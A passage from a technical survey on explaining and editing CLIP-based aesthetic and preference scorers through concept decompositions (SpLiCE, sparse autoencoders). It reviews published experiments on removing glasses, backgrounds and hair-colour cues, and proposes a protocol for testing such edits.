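| CLIP ViT-B/32 image features | 83–85% |
| Best vision model trained without text | 75% |
| Best combination of caption and language model | 60% |
| Captions generated from CLIP, read by GPT-2 | 39% |
| Counts of the words in those captions | 19% |

A bag of caption words thus captured less than a quarter of what CLIP's image features did. SpLiCE's lists should do better because they weight each term and can include terms that a caption leaves out. The language model used to process the captions also accounts for part of the limit. With the same captions, replacing GPT-2 with SBERT raised the share from 39 to 52 per cent, and better captions then added 8 points. Still, a vision model trained without text explained more than any caption did.

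Balance is hard to name for two reasons. People seldom write "well balanced" under a photograph, so CLIP has had few examples that connect the words with the arrangement. Balance also depends on the whole frame, whereas many of the features that Ro and colleagues examined respond to local evidence. Training a support vector machine on labelled examples avoids the first problem but not the second, because it can only use information that the embedding contains.

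Fidelity is mostly the absence of damage, and captions rarely mention that a photograph is sharp and unedited. With non-negative coefficients, the decomposition of a damaged copy can include "blurry", but that of the original may have no corresponding entry. An auditor would then see why the copy scored low but not why the original scored high. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) also warns that image generators can raise a reward by exploiting superficial properties such as brightness, contrast and saturation. People use words like "dark" or "colourful" only when these properties are noticeable, but a generator can gain from increases too small to describe.

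### The experiment nobody has published

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published decomposition of an aesthetic or preference scorer with SpLiCE or an SAE. *Food, Prison, and Exotic Animals* comes close by relating SAE features of CLIP to the view counts of 524,288 YouTube thumbnails. The median view count for the strongest feature was more than 6.5 times that of the whole dataset. However, view counts also depend on upload date and many other factors, and they are not the output of a model that could be decomposed. For language, *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds a pretrained SAE into a reward model for written answers, so that the SAE's features can explain the reward.

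The LAION predictor would be the easiest image scorer to start with. After reducing its head to v and b, one would decompose a varied set of images with several dictionaries for the same ViT-L/14 encoder: SpLiCE's words plus photographic terms, an SAE such as MSAE trained with several seeds, and supervised directions like those of Liu and Wagemans. A random dictionary of the same size would be a baseline.

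The main result would be how much of the variation in scores each part explains. For a part p, which can be one concept's contribution wᵢ(v·dᵢ) or the residual term v·r, the share is

share of p = Cov(p, s) / Var(s)

The shares of all the parts add up to 1, although some can be negative. Grouping the parts into features with checked names, features without reliable names, and the residual would show how much of the score can be explained in words. If most of the score came from features without reliable names, the decomposition would explain little of it, even if it reconstructed the embeddings well.

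The names would then need to pass tests that don't depend on the dictionary. For the WikiArt pictures, the contributions of features that respond to subject and style should account for the 0.93-point difference in score between landscapes and abstract paintings. For pictures of women and men with similar framing and light, the contributions should show whether gender itself changes the score. On Xu's edited faces, the features whose coefficients change should appear to represent blur or exposure rather than skin colour.

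The lightness effect would be the hardest to recover. Xu's index for it on real faces is only 0.074, well below the 0.4 by which MSAE's residual could shift a score in the earlier example. The first step is therefore to compute v·r for the original and edited versions of each face. If v·r accounts for most of the penalty, the dictionary's features will not explain it, even if they are well named.

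## Editing a classifier or scorer through its concepts

If a decomposition suggests that an aesthetic head gives people lower scores when they wear glasses, a developer who wants to remove that influence can edit the embedding, the head or the image encoder. What happens to the residual depends on which one the developer edits.

### Four kinds of edit

In the table, d is a concept direction of length 1, u holds the weights of a head that takes coefficients as input, and x is a vector inside the image encoder.

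| Edit | Calculation | Residual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero a coefficient and rebuild the embedding | z′ = Dw′, where w′ is w with wᵢ = 0 | disappears, unless the developer adds it back |
| Change a head's weight on a concept | s = b + Σ uᵢwᵢ, with uᵢ = 0 | never reaches the head |
| Remove a direction from the embedding | z′ = z − (z·d)d | stays, except for its component along d |
| Ablate a feature inside the encoder | x′ = x − wᵢdᵢ at one layer, then run the later layers | stays if the developer adds the SAE's error back, but later layers transform it |

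Rebuilding the embedding can change a score more than intended. In the earlier example, the first concept contributed 1.2 to the aesthetic score of 5.4, and the residual contributed 0.5. Deleting that concept and rebuilding the embedding from the remaining concepts gives 3.7, because this also removes the residual. Subtracting only the concept's term, wᵢdᵢ, from the original embedding keeps the residual and gives 4.2.

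A head that takes coefficients, such as DN-CBM's classifier, has a separate weight for each concept. Setting a concept's weight to zero has the same effect as setting its coefficient to zero on every image. An existing linear aesthetic head has no per-concept weights, but the developer can remove d from its weight vector v instead of from the embeddings, as with the projection for written text. The new weight vector is v′ = v − (v·d)d.

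Removing a concept's direction from an embedding usually takes away more than zeroing the concept's coefficient. Suppose SpLiCE, with a penalty λ of 0.2, decomposes a picture with coefficients of 0.3 for "glasses" and 0.2 for "sunglasses", and the two directions have a cosine of 0.7. If no other word in the decomposition overlaps with "glasses", the embedding's component along that direction is 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.64, where the final 0.2 is the part that the penalty leaves in the residual. Zeroing the "glasses" coefficient leaves a component of 0.34. Removing the direction leaves none, but it also changes the contribution of every other concept that overlaps with "glasses", perhaps including "face" and "reading".

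The effect of an edit inside the encoder is harder to calculate because the later layers are non-linear and can amplify or offset the change.

### Removing glasses from photographs of celebrities

Bhalla and colleagues tested SpLiCE edits on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled for gender, glasses, hair colour and other attributes. They set the coefficients of "eyewear" and "glasses" to zero, rebuilt the embeddings and classified them zero-shot. They also trained linear probes on the decompositions and made the same edit there. The table gives accuracy.

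| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original CLIP embeddings | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, rebuilt embeddings | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, rebuilt without the glasses concepts | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear probe | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Linear probe after the edit | 0.85 | 0.59 |

Bhalla and colleagues describe the removal as surgical. If half of the people in the test wore glasses, guessing would score 0.50, and the zero-shot edit would have removed half of the above-chance accuracy for glasses and 2 per cent of that for gender. The probe edit would have removed about three quarters and 10 per cent, respectively. Both edits therefore affect glasses far more than gender, but the zero-shot classifier can still detect glasses much of the time.

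The paper does not give the proportion of people with glasses, and the result is harder to interpret if they were rare. If one person in ten wore glasses, a classifier that always answered "no glasses" would score 0.90. An accuracy of 0.69 would then mean that the edited classifier reported glasses on many people without them. The edit could have caused this by making the classifier answer "glasses" more often, even if the embeddings still contained the information about who wore them. Training a new glasses classifier on the edited embeddings would show how much of that information remains.

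The zero-shot test also favours SpLiCE. The classifier compares the image with a text about glasses, whose embedding is probably close to those of the deleted words, so deleting them is almost certain to lower its accuracy. A head trained on ratings may detect glasses along another direction, or through words the edit did not remove.

The most important missing comparison is with a linear probe. A developer could train one on photographs with and without glasses, then remove its direction from the original embeddings. If this removed more of the attribute with the same loss in gender accuracy, SpLiCE's only advantage would be that it needs no labels. Another useful control would be to delete other words with similar coefficients, to measure how much accuracy falls after any deletion of that size.

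Rebuilding alone lowered accuracy on glasses from 0.91 to 0.88. A longer list can avoid this loss. When Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 words per image, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 0.552, the same as with the original embeddings, and on two other datasets it was slightly higher. But a list of 512 words is hard to read and can include more related words that still carry the concept the developer wants to delete.

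### Removing a background

An edit to a scorer should reduce an unwanted influence on the score, but the glasses experiment does not measure such an influence. Bhalla and colleagues came closer to measuring one with the Waterbirds dataset. Its training images mostly show land birds on land and water birds on water, so a classifier can learn to use the background. In those images, the concept with the highest average coefficient for land birds was "bamboo", at 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for water birds. In the more balanced test images, the averages for "bamboo" were 0.010 for land birds and 0.008 for water birds.

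Bhalla and colleagues removed the concepts "bamboo", "forest", "hiking" and "rainforest", along with all two-word concepts containing "forest", from the input of a linear probe. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.48 to 0.60 for water birds on land and fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 for land birds on land.

This is better evidence that an edit can correct a classifier, since the largest change was in the group that the probe had misclassified because of the background. Still, the probe misclassified four in ten of those birds after the edit. Bhalla and colleagues report no results for birds on water, where removing only the land concepts could have had a different effect. They also don't compare the edit with retraining the probe on a balanced set of images, which would need background labels but no dictionary.

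### Increasing a concept to test a classifier

Zaigrajew and colleagues used MSAE to find out which concepts affect a gender classifier. Their single-layer classifier, trained on CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs, had an F1 of about 0.99. They compared its predictions with the coefficients of six named features. High coefficients for "bearded" were associated with predictions of male, and high coefficients for "blondes" with predictions of female. "Glasses" was moderately associated with male.

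Zaigrajew and colleagues then increased the coefficients for a photograph of a woman and one of a man, and converted the results back into CLIP embeddings. The predictions changed in the expected directions, which suggests that the classifier responds to these features and that the associations are not just coincidences in the photographs. The probabilities levelled off as the coefficients grew, and the researchers use the level of each plateau to measure how strongly the classifier associates the concept with a gender.

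However, the plateau may be weak evidence about ordinary pictures. If the edited embedding z + td is rescaled to length 1, it approaches d as t grows, whatever the original photograph was. A linear score then approaches b + v·d, the head's response to the concept alone. This limit does not estimate how the head would score the photograph if the woman in it put on glasses. Even without rescaling, a probability must flatten as it nears 0 or 1.

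Large increases in a concept's coefficient can also take an embedding outside the range of real images. In a search experiment, Zaigrajew and colleagues raised the coefficient of "germany" on a picture of an Irish police car from 0.3 to 20 and then 30, although coefficients above 15 are very rare in the same SAE. A German police car replaced a British one as the second-closest match, but the edited embedding moved steadily away from the original. A scorer trained on real images may respond unpredictably to such embeddings.

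A correction would also have to distinguish between associations, because a beard is reasonable evidence for a gender classifier and glasses are much weaker evidence. The experiment identifies concepts to check, but Zaigrajew and colleagues do not report whether removing "glasses" makes the classifier more accurate for women who wear them.

### Choosing what to edit in a blond-hair classifier

Before editing a head, a developer needs the right names for the directions it uses. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blond hair in CelebA. They then computed v·dᵢ, the classifier's response to each concept direction, for an ordinary TopK SAE and for their group-sparse SAE with masking. They named the directions with the nearest-word rule and listed those with the highest v·dᵢ.

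The ordinary SAE's list contained "beautiful blonde", but also "cactus", "polar bear", "heron" and "Australian shepherd". The group-sparse SAE's list was much more relevant to the task, with "blond girl", "blonde woman", "young blonde" and "britney spears". "Golden retriever" was on both lists. Kaushik and colleagues attribute the difference to the group-sparse SAE's shared image and text directions.

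A developer using the ordinary SAE might decide that a feature named "cactus" cannot matter for photographs of faces and leave it unchanged, even if it is active on pale hair. It is also possible that the name is right and the feature is never active on faces. The value v·dᵢ alone doesn't show which is true, but multiplying it by the feature's average coefficient on CelebA would remove features that faces don't activate.

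In CelebA, blond hair is much more common among women, and the classifier may partly rely on gender. Some of the better names, such as "blond girl" and "blonde woman", combine gender with hair colour, so deleting those concepts to remove the influence of gender would also remove evidence of blond hair. Kaushik and colleagues interpret the classifier without editing it. To correct it, a developer would need a direction for gender that does not include hair colour, for example one derived from pictures of blond men and blond women.

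### How many features can change CLIP's output

Joseph and colleagues measured how precisely single features control CLIP's output, which they call steerability. They used the same CLIP model and SAE size as in their work on written text. For each image, they turned the similarities between its embedding and 5,000 words into probabilities that add up to 1. They then set one feature to a fixed value on all patches, ran the remaining layers and computed the probabilities again. With P and P̃ for the probabilities before and after, steerability is

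S = average over images of Σ (P̃ − P)²

where the sum runs over the words. If the feature moves nearly all the probability to one new word, S is close to 1. If it spreads the probability evenly over n words, S is about 1/n.

Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 features from layer 11 and found 1,322 (11 per cent) with a steerability above 0.10. About 100 of these moved almost all the probability to one word, as a feature for "dragon" did. A feature for "apache" instead spread it over words related to helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue", and another raised "sand", "desert" and "beach". Features that promote several related words can have a clear meaning but a low score because no single word describes them. A feature without a clear meaning can also score too high, since S is the same whether a feature promotes two synonyms or two unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization".

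They also compared the SAE with the 768 coordinates of the vector it decomposes, which they call neurons. They sampled a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons. The sampled features gave access to about 550 of the 5,000 words, and the sampled neurons to about 50. But the sample contained roughly 12,300 features and 192 neurons, so the neurons gave access to more words per unit. The SAE's advantage is that it offers more controls to choose from, which is useful to someone looking for a particular concept.

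A feature's steerability is a poor guide to the effect of deleting it. Joseph and colleagues set the features to 150, a value they chose because larger ones made no further difference. Deletion instead lowers a feature from its usual value to zero. A feature that dominates the output at 150 may have such small values on ordinary images that deleting it barely changes a score.

### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds inside CLIP

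Joseph and colleagues tested deletion on CelebA and Waterbirds, selecting features in the same way as for written text. On CelebA, where CLIP classified gender, they removed features that were more active on blond people. On Waterbirds, where it classified the bird, they removed features for the background. They mainly measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of class and unwanted attribute where CLIP does worst.

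They used validation images to decide how many features to delete. A strict rule maximised overall and worst-group accuracy together, while a relaxed rule allowed a loss of up to 4 per cent in other groups. The controls were deleting random SAE features and deleting neurons selected by the same method. The table gives the best worst-group accuracy from any layer, in per cent.

| Edit | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
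|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78 | 77.78 | 22.43 | 22.43 |
| Selected SAE features | 81.11 | 86.67 | 24.61 | 36.60 |
| Random SAE features | 77.78 | 78.89 | 22.43 | 22.59 |
| Selected neurons | 78.89 | 80.56 | 22.43 | 22.43 |

The selected SAE features did better than both controls on both tasks, which is good evidence that the selection found relevant directions. But the strict gains are very small. CelebA's worst-group figures move in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 photographs, so the increase from 77.78 to 81.11 means six more photographs classified correctly. On Waterbirds the gain is about 14 photographs out of roughly 640.

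The relaxed gains are larger, at 16 and about 90 pictures. Overall accuracy also rose slightly, to 94.72 per cent on CelebA and 70.07 per cent on Waterbirds. But CLIP still misclassified more than 60 per cent of the worst Waterbirds group, which is worse than guessing between two classes. Editing SpLiCE's coefficients raised accuracy for water birds on land from 48 to 60 per cent, but that edit started from a trained probe, so we can't use these results to rank the methods.

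All the figures in the table are somewhat optimistic because they are the best of twelve layers on the test images. The SAE figures are also the best of several SAE types, whereas the neurons had only one version per layer. The main results for Waterbirds combine figures from different SAEs. For layer 2, Joseph and colleagues list an overall accuracy of 71.95 per cent beside a worst-group accuracy of 24.61 per cent, but in the full results the SAE with the 24.61 per cent worst-group accuracy had an overall accuracy of 68.99 per cent. The SAE with the 71.95 per cent overall accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65 per cent.

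Hair colour was easiest to suppress in layers 7 to 9, and backgrounds in layer 2 or 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds mix with other information earlier because they cover much of the picture. This explanation is a guess based on only two tasks, but the results suggest that a developer should try several layers. If a scorer receives only the final embedding, edits can't be made in earlier layers, where they may work best.

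Joseph and colleagues do not say whether they add the SAE's reconstruction error back after an ablation. Their results suggest that they do, since deleting random features left accuracy almost unchanged in nearly every layer. Replacing the encoder's vectors with imperfect reconstructions would probably have changed more predictions.

### Features that people can interpret but not use for control

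*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tests whether features with clear names are good candidates for editing, using an SAE with 65,536 features trained on layer 22 of a large CLIP image encoder.

To measure interpretability, they compared each feature's coefficients over many images with CLIP's similarity between those images and 1,197 concepts. The best-matching concept became the feature's name, and the strength of the match became the feature's interpretability score. To measure steerability, they gave a blank white image to LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures and uses this CLIP encoder. They set one feature to a high value, asked LLaVA to describe the image in one word, and measured how close in meaning the answer was to the feature's name. For each score, they divided the features into those above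 and those below the average.

| | Below-average steerability | Above-average steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Below-average interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| Above-average interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

Of the more interpretable features, 49 per cent had above-average steerability, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Features with good names were therefore only slightly more likely to steer successfully. With another encoder and language model, the figures were 46 and 42 per cent.

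These categories are relative, so they don't show that 18.8 per cent of features are good enough for an edit. Steerability here also depends on whether LLaVA can express the concept in one word about a blank image, which would be difficult for blur or poor framing. An aesthetic head may respond strongly to a feature that never changes LLaVA's answer. For a scorer, a more direct test is to delete the feature from ordinary images and measure the change in score.

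Kulkarni and colleagues also measured the share of concepts in different lists that served as a name for at least one feature. It was 96 per cent for the 1,197 visual concepts, 73 per cent for a list of ImageNet concepts, and 28 per cent for 20,000 common English words. These figures probably understate how many concepts the features represent, because a concept that is never the best match counts as missing even if a feature represents it fairly well under another name. Even so, a developer who wants to edit a given concept may not find a feature with its name.

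### Adding the missing concepts to an SAE

The concept bottleneck SAE of Kulkarni and colleagues is meant to supply such features. They keep only the 30,000 features with the highest sum of interpretability and steerability scores, then add one unit for each concept on a user's list that none of these features represents.

Training has three objectives. The new units and the retained features must together reconstruct the original vector. Each new unit's value must also match the similarity that a smaller CLIP model computes between the image and the concept's name, so nobody has to label images. Finally, encoding the reconstructed vector should give the same concept values, which is meant to ensure that changing a unit changes the vector in a recognisable way.

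| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.203 |
| Discarded features | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| Retained features | 0.238 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.219 |
| Complete concept bottleneck SAE | 0.244 | 0.250 |

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1 per cent in interpretability and 14.5 per cent in steerability across all the models they tested. Most of the gain appears to come from discarding low-scoring features, since the retained features alone score almost the same as the complete model in the table. That gain is partly circular, because they chose the retained features by these same two measures. The new units are easier to interpret than the retained features but less effective for steering.

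A scorer can still use a feature's content after the feature is discarded from the dictionary, because CLIP still encodes that content. Unless the new units reconstruct it, the content moves into the residual, where an auditor can no longer examine it separately.

The new units are still a practical way to add a feature for nudity or watermarks to a dictionary, if the developer trains them on enough examples of each. But their training targets come from CLIP's own text similarities. A "nude" unit could learn to respond to images that contain the written word, and a "balanced composition" unit would be only as good as how well CLIP matches that phrase to images. Human labels would be a better target where CLIP is unreliable.

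### A protocol for a scorer edit

None of these experiments corrects an aesthetic or preference scorer, but they suggest what a convincing test would include. The developer should first state which influence is unwanted and how large it ought to be. For glasses and an aesthetic score, the intended effect might be zero. With s for the score, the developer can estimate the actual effect from pairs of photographs that differ only in the attribute:

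effect = average of [s(with glasses) − s(without glasses)]

The pairs should include pictures on which the chosen feature is inactive, because editing its coefficient can't correct the scores of those pictures. The average difference can also hide an effect. If glasses raise the edited score by 0.5 in half the pairs and lower it by 0.5 in the other half, the average is zero even though glasses change the score in every pair.

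Next, the edited scores should still agree with people's ratings where the attribute is irrelevant. The developer should check closely related content, such as faces and people reading, and count how many images the edit moves across the thresholds in use. For a prompt-based scorer such as PickScore, the developer should also check that it still rewards the attribute when the prompt asks for it, as in "a man wearing glasses".

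The developer should also compare the edit with simpler methods, such as removing a direction fitted to labelled pictures, retraining the head on images in which glasses and ratings are unrelated, or deleting random features that change the embeddings by the same amount. Each method should have access to the same labels. The developer should choose the features, layer and strength on one set of images and report results on another, because picking the best of many layers and SAEs after seeing the test results would inflate them.

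An edit that works on existing photographs can still fail when an image generator optimises the score. Suppose a head's weight vector has length 1 and points exactly along the true direction a of an unwanted attribute, and the developer removes a dictionary direction d that has a cosine of 0.8 with a. The remaining response to the attribute is

v′·a = v·a − (v·d)(d·a) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36

A generator can keep increasing the attribute as long as the response is positive, so an effect of about a third of its former size can still be a problem, even if it might seem acceptable on ordinary photographs. If the head is non-linear, the generator may also produce images on which the response is larger than average.

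The developer should therefore optimise images against both the original and the edited scorer, as Magid and colleagues did with unedited scorers, and measure the attribute throughout. People or a detector that does not use CLIP should do the measuring, since a CLIP-based detector could miss the same cases as the scorer. For nudity, the developer would compare the amount of exposed skin after the same number of optimisation steps and after the same gain in score, and would include a scorer corrected with a labelled direction in the comparison.
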